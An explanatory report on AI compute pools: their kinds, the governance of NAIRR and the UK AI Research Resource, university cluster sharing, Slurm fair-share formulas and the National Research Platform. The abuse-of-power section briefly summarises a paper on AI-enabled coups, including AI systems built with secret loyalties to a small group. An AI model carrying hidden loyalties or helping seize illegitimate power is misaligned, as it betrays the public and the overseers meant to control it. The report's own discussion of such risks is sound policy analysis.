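# Governance and free-riding problems in cooperatives that pool AI compute

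## What is a compute pool, and why is it proposed as a check on power?

In a compute pool, several parties share computing capacity under common rules. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025) traces the practice to the late twentieth century, when governments began setting up national supercomputing centres for work such as climate modelling and nuclear weapons simulation. Artificial intelligence has revived the practice because AI chips cost too much for universities to buy nearly as many as large companies do.

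Pooling compute saves money, but part of the recent interest in it is political. A few companies own most of the machines, and most people use the best AI systems through company services, on terms the companies set. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on AI and institutional power, proposes public AI infrastructure, among other checks, so that states and citizens have some AI capability of their own. A compute pool is one way to build that infrastructure.

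### Compute, training, inference and weights

In AI, compute means the processing capacity used to train or run models. Most of it comes from GPUs, chips that suit AI because they do many calculations at once. The usual unit is the GPU-hour, which is one GPU working for one hour. To compare different machines, analysts express their capacity as an equivalent number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip.

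Training a model means running it over a very large body of text or images and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights or parameters, until its predictions are good. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes the weights as capturing what the model has learned. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) puts the cost of training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at an estimated $60 million to $100 million, which the developer pays once. Inference means running the finished model to get answers, and whoever runs it pays for every question.

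Some developers keep their models' weights secret and sell access over the internet. Others publish the weights, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes these open-weight models from fully open-source ones, because most developers who release weights withhold the training code and data. A pool can run and adapt a model with the weights alone, but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

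### Four kinds of pool

Pools differ most in who owns the machines and who makes the decisions.

| Kind of pool | Who owns the machines | Who may use them | Who decides | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public programme | Governments and state-funded laboratories, sometimes with companies that donate capacity | Researchers, and in some programmes firms, whose applications succeed | Officials and the reviewers they appoint | Taxpayers, sometimes with corporate donors |
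| Institutional consortium | The consortium, or each institution separately | Staff and students of the member institutions | A board on which the institutions sit | The institutions, often with state grants |
| Member-owned cooperative | The members jointly | The members | The members, usually with one vote each | The members, through fees or shares |
| Open volunteer or token network | Individuals and firms, each keeping its own machine | Projects that the organisers choose, or anyone who pays in the network's digital token | The organisers, or holders of the token | Volunteers, through their electricity bills, or users who buy tokens |

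The best-documented compute pools are public programmes. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) describes the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), in which the US government works with 26 companies and nonprofits. Government supercomputers supply part of the pilot's capacity, and firms such as Microsoft and Nvidia donate cloud credits and other resources. The nearest European equivalent, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, has a budget of about 7 billion euros for 2021 to 2027 and gives researchers free access to shared supercomputers. Companies can also apply if they commit to publishing their results. Nagar and Eaves also describe Empire AI, a consortium through which New York's leading universities share high-performance machines.

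Neither of the large public programmes, NAIRR and EuroHPC, is governed by its users. In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) classifies NAIRR as a "quasi-commons" because administrators rather than users decide who is eligible and how much each project gets, and finds that EuroHPC's users have similarly little control. A compute cooperative would, in principle, give its users that control. But the cooperatives Garrido-Merchán describes pool data. They are modelled on credit unions, which are banks owned by their depositors, and one of their weaknesses is that they lack the compute to do much with that data. A cooperative that owns GPUs and runs large models for its members is, for now, closer to a design than to an established institution.

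Volunteer networks have a record in science. Folding@home, for example, has used volunteers' home computers to simulate proteins for years. The case for token networks is more general. *Counterweights and Complementarities* (2026) argues that blockchain systems, which keep a shared ledger without a central operator, aim to spread control across their users. The designers may not achieve this where votes depend on token holdings, because one rich holder can have more say than a thousand small ones.

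Davies and Vipra instead classify public schemes by how the money reaches users, so they include vouchers that researchers spend with commercial cloud companies. A voucher widens access only while the cloud company is willing to sell. If a pool is meant to check power, ownership of the machines therefore matters more than their hourly price.

### From published weights to a check on power

The argument for compute pools starts from the fact that a model's weights do nothing until someone loads them onto a machine. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, call weights on their own "inert". Large current models need many chips to run. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the developer's own description, *Kimi K3*. Its files take up about 1.56 terabytes.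 An H100 AI chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill twenty of them, and each simultaneous user needs more memory. Northflank, a cloud company, reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more AI chips for a working service and has published no minimum.

A well-funded laboratory could run K3 for its own staff without joining a pool. Newer chips have several times the memory of an H100, and Dell lists a single server model as compatible with K3, so the laboratory could buy one. Smaller open models run on a laptop. The case for sharing begins with larger groups of users, because one server cannot serve a parliament or a country's newsrooms at the speed people expect.

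Few organisations own machines on that scale. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chip purchases, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. The estimate misses some owners, and it compares chips by their top speed, which is a rough guide to their usefulness. The other 29% includes compute held by Chinese customers and the AI developer xAI, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) tracks as separate owners. By contrast, Nagar and Eaves calculated in August 2025 that NAIRR provided the equivalent of roughly 5,000 H100s for the whole American research community.

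Holders of small amounts of compute might together have enough to run a strong open model. The 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for K3 are a little over 1% of NAIRR's 5,000, and *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, lists Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100, among those that K3 supported at launch. The comparison is crude because Moonshot's recommendation assumes tightly connected chips, while NAIRR's capacity is spread over several sites and includes donated cloud credit. Still, it suggests that a pool the size of NAIRR could keep such a model running for a limited group of people. Pools can also train models. BigScience, an open scientific collaboration, built the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM on a French public supercomputer and released its weights. But frontier models have since grown far larger, and *The End of the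 Foundation Model Era* estimates that the compute behind each new generation was growing four to five times a year. A pool that starts from somebody else's published weights does not need the compute to train such a model itself.

A pool that runs open models depends on other organisations to publish them. Tan and colleagues observe that well-capitalised private companies trained all of the strongest and most-used open models, and that a company such as Meta can stop releasing them at any time. The pool would keep the copies it already had, but they would slowly go out of date. Open models also lag somewhat behind the best closed ones. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026), in which physicists consider running open models on their institutions' own hardware, puts the usual estimate of the lag at six months to a year and warns that researchers who had to rely on open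 models alone would be at a disadvantage. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the lag since January 2026 at about four months, on an index that combines many tests. A four-month lag is probably acceptable for a reporter sorting a hundred thousand leaked documents, but it may not be for a security team facing an attacker who has the newest model.

The most practical objection to compute pools is that they are unnecessary, because commercial hosts already rent out open models cheaply. Tan and colleagues reply that this confuses present availability with long-term stability, since a host can withdraw its terms. *Multi-GPU MoE Inference with Adaptive Expert Offloading* (2026), an engineering paper on running models in-house, likewise lists changes in quotas, prices and availability among the reasons for doing so. The objection is a good one under normal conditions, when renting will often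 be cheaper. But a pool is best understood as insurance against a host refusing service, and people are known to put off buying insurance.

Sources also disagree about how much open weights distribute power. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says they spread the ability to develop and govern AI beyond a few incumbents. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that studies of open-model platforms also find hierarchies, which result from unequal compute, data and expertise. Shared compute would address the first of these inequalities, but it would bring only partial independence. *Public AI*, a policy essay on the OECD's AI website, accepts that most public initiatives will still depend on commercial providers for compute and on the few firms that design and make chips.

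### What counts as an abuse of power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes the extreme case, in which one person or a small group uses advanced AI to seize power illegitimately. Coups have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse. AI systems that could do their work would remove the need for their cooperation. The paper identifies three sources of danger: AI systems loyal to a head of state or a chief executive instead of to the law, AI systems with secret loyalties that somebody has built in, and a small group's exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities.

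As a workable definition, a government or company abuses its power when it uses its control over AI to take or keep authority that the law does not give it, or to prevent the people whose job is to hold it to account from doing it. Cutting off an audit office's access to AI in the middle of an investigation would be an abuse under this definition, but an ordinary commercial decision, such as raising prices or retiring an old model, would not.

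Suppose a ministry pressures an AI company to close the accounts of a newspaper that is examining the ministry's contracts, and the newspaper's reporters rely on the company's model to search and translate documents. A pool that already had an open model running could give the newspaper an allocation, meaning a stated amount of capacity for a stated time, and its reporters could keep working with a somewhat weaker tool. The pool could do the same for a court that has lost its research system, or for legislators who want to check the executive's claims with a model that the executive does not control. It could also withdraw capacity from a member that used the pool's machines for unlawful surveillance. Whatever its merits, the suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026 showed that access can be lost suddenly.

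All of these examples concern exclusive access. A pool can narrow the gap between those who have powerful AI and those who do not, but it offers little protection against a hidden loyalty inside an army's own systems. Open weights are also available to people who would abuse them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) opposes publishing the most capable models because a developer can monitor use and revoke access on a model it hosts, but not on downloaded copies. A pool that hosts an open model can do both on its own service. That may reassure people who worry about misuse, but it also lets the pool's managers watch the newspaper's queries and cut the newspaper off, much as the company could.

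### The problems that the argument assumes away

Economists call a good rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if its owner can keep people from using it. Compute is both, while published weights are, for practical purposes, neither. Tan and colleagues compare open models to a library whose books are free but whose catalogue is so large that nobody can find anything without hiring a guide. The guide's time is limited, and so is a pool's compute, so every GPU-hour that goes to the newspaper is taken from some member's research.

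Free-riding means benefiting from a pool while contributing less than one's share of its costs. This should be manageable for the computing itself, since a pool can meter each member's use and turn away those who have not paid. But a pool cannot limit its protection against abuse to paying members. If it keeps the courts and the press working through a crisis, everybody in the country benefits, including the institutions that declined to join. Those institutions therefore have a strong incentive to let others pay for machines that sit idle until a crisis, a pattern described in the economic theory of collective action.

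Capture means that one member, donor or government gains control of a pool's decisions for its own ends. Davies and Vipra recommend insulating public compute strategies from industry lobbying, and warn that careless investment could entrench the dominant companies it was meant to counterbalance. Tan and colleagues acknowledge the danger and point to public successes such as the Hubble Space Telescope, the physics laboratory CERN, and GPS, which belongs to the American military. These examples show that public bodies can build difficult things, but they are weaker evidence of how such bodies behave when their main funder wants something improper.

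Using a compute pool to check power therefore depends on several decisions. Somebody has to give up machine time at short notice, perhaps weeks into a long training run. Somebody has to judge that an abuse is taking place, even though the accused government will say it is enforcing the law and some members will agree. And somebody has to be able to refuse an order to stop. Garrido-Merchán, drawing on earlier work on compute governance, notes that compute is easy to meter and to deny, which makes it a convenient means of control for states as well as companies. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) raises the possibility that officials could use controls built into chips for the "politically motivated denial of computing access". Public programmes have most of the machines but are the most exposed, because the government whose conduct is in question may own the building, employ the operators and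 pay for the electricity.

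## How do publicly funded pools divide their capacity?

Most publicly funded pools divide their capacity by merit review, which research agencies also use for grants. Researchers describe a project and estimate how much computing it needs, experts judge the proposal, and administrators give machine time to the projects that pass. NAIRR, which the National Science Foundation (NSF) leads for the US government, works this way.

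### One request to NAIRR

According to NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, researchers and teachers at American universities, non-profits and public agencies can apply for computing, and so can start-ups and small businesses with federal grants. Applicants can ask for as much computing as they can justify, but they need to find money for salaries elsewhere because NAIRR does not fund the research itself.

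The proposal runs to three pages at most, and much depends on the arithmetic. Michael and Middelkoop (2025), in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, show applicants a weak example, a request for 18,000 hours on nodes with four GPUs each, or 72,000 GPU-hours. The applicant cites earlier experiments that took between 500 and 2,000 GPU-hours and never explains how to get from those to the total. In a strong example, the applicant starts from a measured 500 GPU-hours for one training run and works up from there, task by task. (Another example that they rate as excellent, a request for OpenAI credit to answer questions on a public website, puts the monthly bill $40 too low. Apparently small slips do no harm.)

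At least two reviewers read each proposal, in rounds that close around the middle of the month. The reviewers are volunteers, according to text from the NAIRR website that the grants directory Granted AI reproduces. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists what they look for: a project that fits NAIRR's focus areas, a feasible method, an experienced team that is ready to start, a real need for NAIRR's machines, and a sensible resource estimate. The process draws on the procedures of a consortium that handled computing requests during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to an NSF award abstract that GrantEngine reproduces.

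A matching committee, with a representative from every organisation that supplies resources, then assigns the successful projects to machines. It can reduce a request, or move the project elsewhere if a machine is full. The biologist should hear within three months, and the supplier then takes one to three weeks to get her started. NAIRR's older FAQ gives a quicker target, with a decision by the end of the following month for requests that arrive by the 15th. The real wait may differ from both targets. If she only wants to test her method, she can ask for a start-up allocation on one machine for up to three months and expect an answer in two weeks.

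She then has 12 months to use her allocation. According to Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, a guide for the university's applicants, she must also send short updates after one month and six months, submit a three-page final report, and publish her results openly. NAIRR posts her name, abstract and the resources she received on its website.

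If she never uses the hours, the 12-month limit eventually frees them. The US Department of Energy, which allocates time on its own supercomputers separately, reclaims unused hours sooner. Under the DOE Office of Science's *Allocation Reduction Information*, a project that had used only 8,000 of its 100,000 hours by 1 November 2026 would lose a quarter of the remaining 92,000, and half of what was left the following March if its usage was still below 25%. Project leaders get two weeks' warning and can ask for an exemption. At NERSC, one of the department's computing centres, the reclaimed hours go back to the department's managers, who redistribute them according to their own priorities. The rule is sensible for research, but a pool that held back capacity for a political emergency would need an exemption, because its unused reserve would look the same as a neglected project.

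### How much NAIRR has to give

According to NSF, NAIRR had supported more than 800 research projects by September 2026, up from just over 400 a year earlier. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, counts about 900 research teams and educators. NSF lists 13 other federal agencies and 28 companies, nonprofits and foundations as partners, though their contributions range from supercomputer time to a census of agriculture.

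The best available figures on demand come from slides that the NAIRR Pilot team prepared in spring 2025, which list more than 600 requests and 350 approved projects. The approval rate was about 58%, or somewhat higher if some requests were still under review. By comparison, NSF funded 19% of the grant proposals it received in fiscal 2025, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026). Machine time therefore looks much easier to get than a grant. But an approved project may get fewer hours than it requested, and the figures exclude people who needed computing and did not apply, a group that could be large. The same paper cites a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers in which a typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing.

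NAIRR's supply of chips is harder to estimate. Nagar and Eaves put it at 5,000 H100s, which matches an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. But CSET added that most of those machines were not available to NAIRR all year, and that many were already close to full with other work. The January 2026 slides by Dahan and colleagues list 1,360 H100-class chips in federally supported machines at five supercomputing centres. Moonshot recommends 64 chips for running Kimi K3, which would take up most of the 80 H100s at Pittsburgh, one of the five centres. NAIRR could host such a model, but only by displacing many researchers.

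### What the operations centre changes

NAIRR was meant to be a two-year pilot. In September 2026 NSF gave it a longer-term organisation, the NAIRR Operations Center, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center leads in collaboration with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The award provides $35 million over five years. Bruch describes the center's work as building a single website for finding and requesting resources, training and supporting users, coordinating suppliers, and gradually taking over functions from the pilot.

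NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), the call for proposals that led to the award, bars spending the money on research, on buying or running the machines that researchers use, or on competitions to choose new ones. For computing capacity, NAIRR still depends on separately funded federal supercomputers and on donors. NSF's list of contributions shows that Nvidia pledged $24 million of cloud computing to the pilot and Microsoft $20 million of credits, so the two companies promised more than the centre will receive in five years. These contributions are not permanent, and Dahan and colleagues list the Nvidia, Amazon and Google clouds as "on pause", as Michael and Middelkoop had four months earlier.

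NAIRR's allocation process will not change soon either. The centre has 12 months to propose how it would handle allocations and user support, and any handover would take at least six months after NSF approves the plan. Somebody who applies early in 2027 will therefore probably still go through the pilot's process. Users will gain a forum, independent of the centre, with its own elected chair and board. The forum will pass on their feedback about how NAIRR runs, but it will have no vote on who gets access to the machines.

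Congress and the White House determine whether the centre receives all its money. FABBS's *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026) reports that the president requested about $4 billion for NSF in fiscal 2027, compared with $8.75 billion the year before, and that a House subcommittee recommended $7 billion. The president's request would cut the NSF directorate that runs NAIRR by 63%, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). OpenMined's *Two Years In* explains that a bipartisan bill reintroduced in March 2025 would write NAIRR into law and let it accept private donations. This would make the programme harder to abolish, but Congress would still have to fund it each year.

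### The UK buys its own machines

The British programme, the AI Research Resource (AIRR), relies much less on donations. It offers time on Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and on a second machine at Cambridge, which the government's guidance page, *AI Research Resource*, now lists as Zenith instead of the older Dawn. Isambard-AI has more than 5,000 Nvidia chips of the H100 generation, about four times as many as all the federally supported machines on NAIRR's January list combined. *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025) describes a £1 billion government commitment to expand the country's compute twentyfold in five years.

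Applicants choose a route by the amount of compute they need. According to Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*, a newcomer can ask for up to 10,000 GPU-hours and a small or medium-sized British company for up to 20,000, each for up to three months. Larger projects compete for between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours in a competition run by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), a public research funder. UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* ties this competition to the government's "AI for Science" priorities, such as nuclear fusion and medical research.

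British officials steer this capacity more openly than American ones. In an earlier call, UKRI offered 8 million GPU-hours in lots of 200,000 to 1 million, enough for between 8 and 40 projects. It said it preferred work that served the government's five missions, which included economic growth and "safer streets". Officials can also choose some users directly. Sovereign AI, a government unit that backs British AI companies, can give a small number of firms that it considers strategically significant access to the same machines.

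The UK has also tried a partial lottery in its Innovator route. According to StartupMag, assessors sort proposals into three tiers, and those in the top tier get machine time first. Proposals in the middle tier that pass a quality threshold may then enter a partly random selection until the hours run out. A lottery makes sense here because reviewers can usually recognise the best and worst proposals, but their ranking of the rest is partly a matter of taste, and a draw is harder to manipulate than a ranking. UKRI and the science ministry still make the final decisions, so the lottery limits the assessors' discretion more than the officials'.

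### Priorities, judgements and ownership

Scientists have only one of the three powers in these programmes, and in the UK they share it, though peer review can give the impression that they are in charge.

| Power | NAIRR | UK AI Research Resource |
|---|---|---|
| Setting priorities | NSF and other federal agencies | The government, through its missions and science priorities |
| Judging proposals | Volunteer reviewers, then a matching committee of suppliers | Assessors, with final decisions by UKRI and the science ministry on the Innovator route |
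| Owning the machines | Supercomputing centres, federal agencies and donor companies | Publicly funded machines at two universities |

Whoever sets a pool's priorities influences which projects get compute before reviewers see any proposals. The first NAIRR Pilot call, in 2024, emphasised safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Columbia's guide also lists cancer, agriculture and climate as focus areas. By September 2025, the programme had issued a new list that named none of these and put more weight on AI-driven discovery and automation. NAIRR may still consider other projects "secondarily". Reviewers may otherwise judge a climate project by the same criteria as before, but it now starts at a disadvantage.

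NSF can also affect NAIRR's users through its ordinary grants. Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* reports that from April 2025 NSF cancelled many grants, including some for deepfake detection, that government investigators considered too focused on diversity, equity and inclusion. These grants funded research, not machine time, but NAIRR expects its users to have research funding already, so a researcher who loses a grant may be unable to use an approved allocation.

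Owners have more direct control over how their resources are used. Anthropic contributed access to its Claude model to the pilot for ten researchers on climate-related projects, and OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for work on AI safety, evaluations and social impacts. Each company chose what its donation would support. Governments have the same control over public machines, which they can redirect or withdraw.

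The newspaper from the previous section, which is investigating a ministry's contracts, would struggle to use a programme like this. It could apply to NAIRR only if it was a non-profit or a small business with a federal grant, and its project would need to fit a focus area. If it succeeded, NAIRR would publish the project's title and abstract, which the ministry could read. Applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask NAIRR to hide their proposals from its private partners, which helps people who study those companies, but they cannot hide their proposals from the government because it runs the process.

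### Does merit review divide capacity well?

Merit review prevents waste fairly well. An applicant who has to show a measured running time, a plan and a team ready to start is unlikely to request a thousand GPUs just in case. The time limits and progress reports deal with many of those who do. A wait of up to three months is tolerable for scientific work planned a year ahead.

AI research often moves faster than that. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (Gil and Jha, 2024) reports on an NSF workshop where AI researchers and supercomputing specialists discussed the problems. AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, which have frequent deadlines, and they saw shared machines with uniform queues as potentially unreliable when they needed them most. Exploratory work was also a bad fit for competitive proposals, because nobody can say in advance how many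 experiments it will take. Small projects suffered more than large ones because getting approval and learning a new system takes about as much effort for a student's experiment as for a big training run. One suggestion was to approve a research theme and leave the detailed plan to the researchers.

Limited evidence suggests that large research universities get most of the capacity. Allen and Taufer found that researchers at R1 universities, the most research-intensive category in the US, made up about 71% of users of NSF's shared national computing resources from 2014 to 2023 and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. These figures predate NAIRR, which started in January 2024. They also do not prove that reviewers favour big universities, because those universities employ many of the people who need supercomputers. To settle the question, NSF would have to publish success rates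 by type of institution. Still, the application process could plausibly favour large universities. They have staff who help with proposals, while lecturers at teaching colleges have to fit proposal writing around their classes. Reviewers also want evidence that a team has worked at a similar scale before, which is hard to provide for anyone who has never had access to a large machine.

The people who run these programmes know about the problem. NAIRR offers start-up allocations partly so that newcomers can collect the measurements a full proposal needs, and it holds monthly office hours. PSC, the Pittsburgh centre, received NSF money in 2025 to assign a staff expert to each of the 30 NAIRR projects on its Bridges-2 machine. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes plans for regional hubs that would combine machines with teaching. Some researchers at smaller universities do get allocations. Government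 Technology reports that Hongbo Zhang at Middle Tennessee State University, whose work on farm robots needed more computing than the campus had, got time at Pittsburgh through NAIRR.

These measures probably help, but mostly people who already know about NAIRR and have decided to apply. Gil and Jha found that many AI researchers did not know about the national machines or were uncomfortable competing for them. NSF's *Annual Evaluation Plan* (2025) included an evaluation of the pilot for fiscal 2026, but it would cover only one topic area, either lessons for the full programme or early research results. It is unlikely to reveal much about the people whom NAIRR turned away or never reached.

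Users also contribute very little under merit review. They must submit some reports and share their results openly, but they don't have to provide money or machines. This is deliberate, since public programmes exist largely for people who have no machines to offer, and charging them would defeat the purpose. But users have little leverage when the terms change, because they have no contribution to withdraw. NAIRR needs only reviewers' time from its community, and applicants can free-ride on it because they all benefit from careful reviewing whether or not they volunteer to do any.

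Perhaps this is why so many researchers still prefer to own their machines. A group with its own cluster knows that it will be available the week before a deadline. Some of the groups that Gil and Jha describe had pooled their machines and agreed whose deadlines came first, but graduate students had to maintain the hardware when they should have been doing research.

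## How do institutions share machines they own?

Research groups that want the certainty of owning their machines can still share them, because few groups keep them busy all the time. Many universities have similar rules, which give owners priority on the machines they bought and let other people use them when they are idle. The owner can interrupt those other users at any time.

### Owners and guests

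Stanford's Sherlock is a cluster, a set of servers, called nodes, that run as one system. Individual research groups bought most of its nodes, according to Stanford Research Computing's *Concepts*. Guests can use these nodes, but if the owner submits a job, the scheduler, a program that decides which job runs where, stops the guest's job and puts it back in the queue. Owners seem to like the terms, since the groups' purchases took Sherlock from 120 nodes to more than 1,000 in less than three years.

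Owners give up some control. Stanford's staff run the machines, and an owner cannot alter the hardware, bypass the scheduler or use a node to host a public website. In return, the university provides the building, power, cooling and repairs. This is probably a good trade for most groups, since otherwise a graduate student often has to maintain the machines.

Guests get access on the condition that their jobs can be interrupted. The University of Pittsburgh's *Preemptible Partitions* describes the university's terms. Guest time is free, but when a regular user or an investor needs the machine, the scheduler kills the guest's job after 30 seconds. The job later restarts from the beginning unless it has saved a checkpoint, a copy of its progress on disk, so a long job without checkpoints may never finish.

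Interruptions may be rare in practice. Stanford Research Computing cites a 2020 analysis in which owners interrupted fewer than 3% of jobs. But the analysis predates the current demand for GPUs, and its figure understates the risk for long jobs, such as training a model for a week, because a cluster runs many short jobs that finish before any owner returns.

Guests have a harder time when owners keep the machines in their own labs and can withdraw them at will. *ReclaimNet* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a sharing system that ran for two months on 54 nodes in four buildings of a university campus. Owners gave no notice in 42% of withdrawals. These withdrawals clustered around lunch and early evening, and as many as seven nodes left at once. The system saved checkpoints more often when withdrawals were likely, and guests lost 66% less work than under the usual method of stopping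 a job and requeuing it. *GPUnion* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier campus system that moved 94% of displaced jobs to other machines.

Better software can therefore make guest time much more useful for research, but a live service is harder to protect from interruption. If the newspaper investigating a ministry ran its model on borrowed nodes, its reporters could lose the model whenever an owner came back to work. They would need machines that no owner could reclaim, or a promise from the owners not to interrupt.

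Some universities buy machines for everyone on campus to use. Morgridge Institute's *HTCondor GPU Admin*, a set of slides about a computing centre in Wisconsin, distinguishes GPUs that research groups own from "open capacity" that the university bought for everybody. Nobody can interrupt a job on the open GPUs. Harvard may do something similar. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity* (2026), the university's Kempner Institute has 1,144 GPUs and gives its own affiliates priority. Harvard is considering a second cluster of about the same size, which a director of the institute described as a resource for the whole university.

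### The fair-share formula

Owner priority does not settle which guest gets an idle machine. Many clusters use fair share for this, a rule that moves groups up the queue when they have recently used less than their entitlement and down when they have used more. Slurm, a scheduler common on research clusters, originally calculated it as follows:

F = 2^(−U/S)

*Depth-Oblivious Fair-share Factor*, by SchedMD, which maintains Slurm, gives the original formula for members at the top level, such as the universities in a consortium, as F = 2^(−U/S). S is the member's entitled share of the cluster and U is its share of recent use, both as fractions of the total. F runs from 0 to 1, and a higher value moves a member's jobs up the queue. A member that has used exactly its share gets 0.5, and one that has used nothing gets 1.

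Suppose three universities own a cluster together. University A is entitled to half of it but has recently accounted for a quarter of the use, so its U/S is 0.25/0.5, or 0.5, and its F is 2^(−0.5), or about 0.71. University B is entitled to a tenth but has accounted for 30% of the use, so its U/S is 3 and its F is 2^(−3), or 0.125. University C has the rest.

| University | Entitled share (S) | Share of recent use (U) | Original score, 2^(−U/S) | Current ratio, S/U |
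|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 2.0 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.125 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.89 |

A's jobs go ahead of B's when both are waiting and all else is equal. But an idle machine helps no one, so B's job starts whatever its score if nobody else wants the machine.

The University of Kansas uses the original fair-share formula and sets each group's share by the number of nodes it bought. The university's *Fairshare and Job Priority* shows that ownership affects priority far more than the formula does. A job on a group's own nodes gets 20,000 priority points and a job in the shared queue gets 400, so owners always go first and fair share mostly determines the order of other groups' jobs.

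Kansas sets a half-life of seven days for past use, so use from a week ago counts half as much as use today. If B, which has used three times its entitlement, stopped submitting jobs while the cluster as a whole stayed equally busy, its share of recent use would fall from 0.30 to 0.15 after one week and 0.075 after two. Its score would rise from 0.125 to 0.35 and then to 0.59, which is better than the score of a member using exactly its share.

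Forgetting past usage also hurts generous members. If A lets others use its half of the cluster for a year, its score still cannot exceed 1, and most of that advantage disappears within weeks once A gets busy. Credit systems try to correct this by keeping a record of past lending.

Slurm changed its default method in version 19.05. The new method, which Cox and Morrison describe in *Fair Tree Fairshare Algorithm*, divides S by U. A gets 2.0 and B gets 0.33, and anything above 1 means that a member has used less than its share. The order of the three universities stays the same because both calculations depend only on the ratio of use to entitlement. Administrators can still choose the original formula, as Kansas has.

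Fair Tree changed how users within each member are treated. It ranks the universities, then the users within each one, and converts each user's place in the full list into a score. If each university in the example had two users, A's would score 1.0 and 0.83, C's 0.67 and 0.5, and B's 0.33 and 0.17. A student at B who has never run a job therefore waits behind the heaviest user at A. New Zealand's national research system also compares institutions before it compares their projects, according to NeSI's *Fair Share*. Comparing institutions first stops a university from gaining priority by opening more accounts, but it also lowers a light user's priority when a colleague uses the system heavily.

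None of these calculations measures whether the shares are fair, because S is an input that administrators set. Kansas bases it on purchases, but a consortium could base it on student numbers or a political deal, and the arithmetic would work equally well.

### The National Research Platform

The National Research Platform (NRP) combines machines owned by many institutions, across the United States and at a few sites abroad, into what users see as one large cluster. It began as the Pacific Research Platform, a project to test fast network links between universities. Weitzel, Graves and colleagues (2025), in *The National Research Platform*, report that by spring 2025 it had more than 1,400 GPUs in over 420 nodes at more than 70 sites. NJEdge (2026) reports that the platform had 84 organisations in January 2026 and still "over 1,400" GPUs, so the membership may be growing faster than the hardware.

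Its users come from a wider range of institutions than those of most supercomputers. In 2024, individual campus researchers had 525 project accounts and used more than three-quarters of the GPU-hours. They came from 50 campuses, including community colleges and 23 institutions that mainly serve minority students.

Some institutions contribute so that the platform's staff will take over their system administration. Others want services that they could not easily run alone, such as ready-made notebooks for teaching or language models hosted on the platform. The University of Missouri joined because its researchers already used the platform and wanted more of it. Other institutions provide rack space, power and network connections for machines that somebody else bought.

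Some contributors share because a grant requires it. Recent calls under NSF's Campus Cyberinfrastructure programme require recipients to share 20% of the resources. A university can meet this condition by putting hardware into the NRP, whose staff then train the university's users and help look after the machines. The platform therefore gets some hardware without relying on goodwill, but that part of its supply depends on the federal programme continuing, and the rule gives recipients no reason to share more than 20%.

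Contributors to the National Research Platform keep some privileges. When the platform limited access to its A100s, powerful Nvidia chips that were in short supply, it exempted the groups that had contributed them, according to the platform's *Reservations on NRP*. Contributors can also ask the platform to reserve their own nodes for them. Owners decide how much technical control to hand over. A site can let the platform's administrators manage everything down to the firmware, which is the easiest option for a small college but leaves it with the least control. It can also supply a machine with its operating system installed or, in special cases, keep its own cluster and link it to the platform.

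The A100 limits came with a reservation system, which Weitzel and colleagues credit with raising average GPU utilisation across the platform from 21.49% to 31.37%. A plausible explanation is that people had been occupying A100s for work that a cheaper chip could do. The reservations probably helped, but the undated before-and-after figures don't show how much, because demand for GPUs was growing anyway and would also have raised utilisation.

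Idle chips are only part of the problem, because users can also hold chips without giving them much to do. Research groups used 6.6 million GPU-hours over a 12-month period that ended in spring 2025. If all 1,400 GPUs had been available throughout, this would be a little over half of the possible hours, well above 31% utilisation. The two figures could both be right if the GPU-hours include time when chips were held but barely used. The National Research Platform's *Cluster Policies* limit each user to four running jobs that fall below its efficiency standards. One of these standards is that a job must use more than 40% of the GPU capacity it requested. Accounts that repeatedly waste capacity risk a ban.

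Jia and colleagues found a similar problem in 2026 on a campus where average utilisation across 54 nodes was below 35%. They attribute this to timing, since machines were often free when nobody needed them and busy when people did. The study covers one unnamed campus over two months, and most of the nodes held gaming or workstation cards. Still, two quite different collections of university GPUs were both idle or nearly idle about two-thirds of the time.

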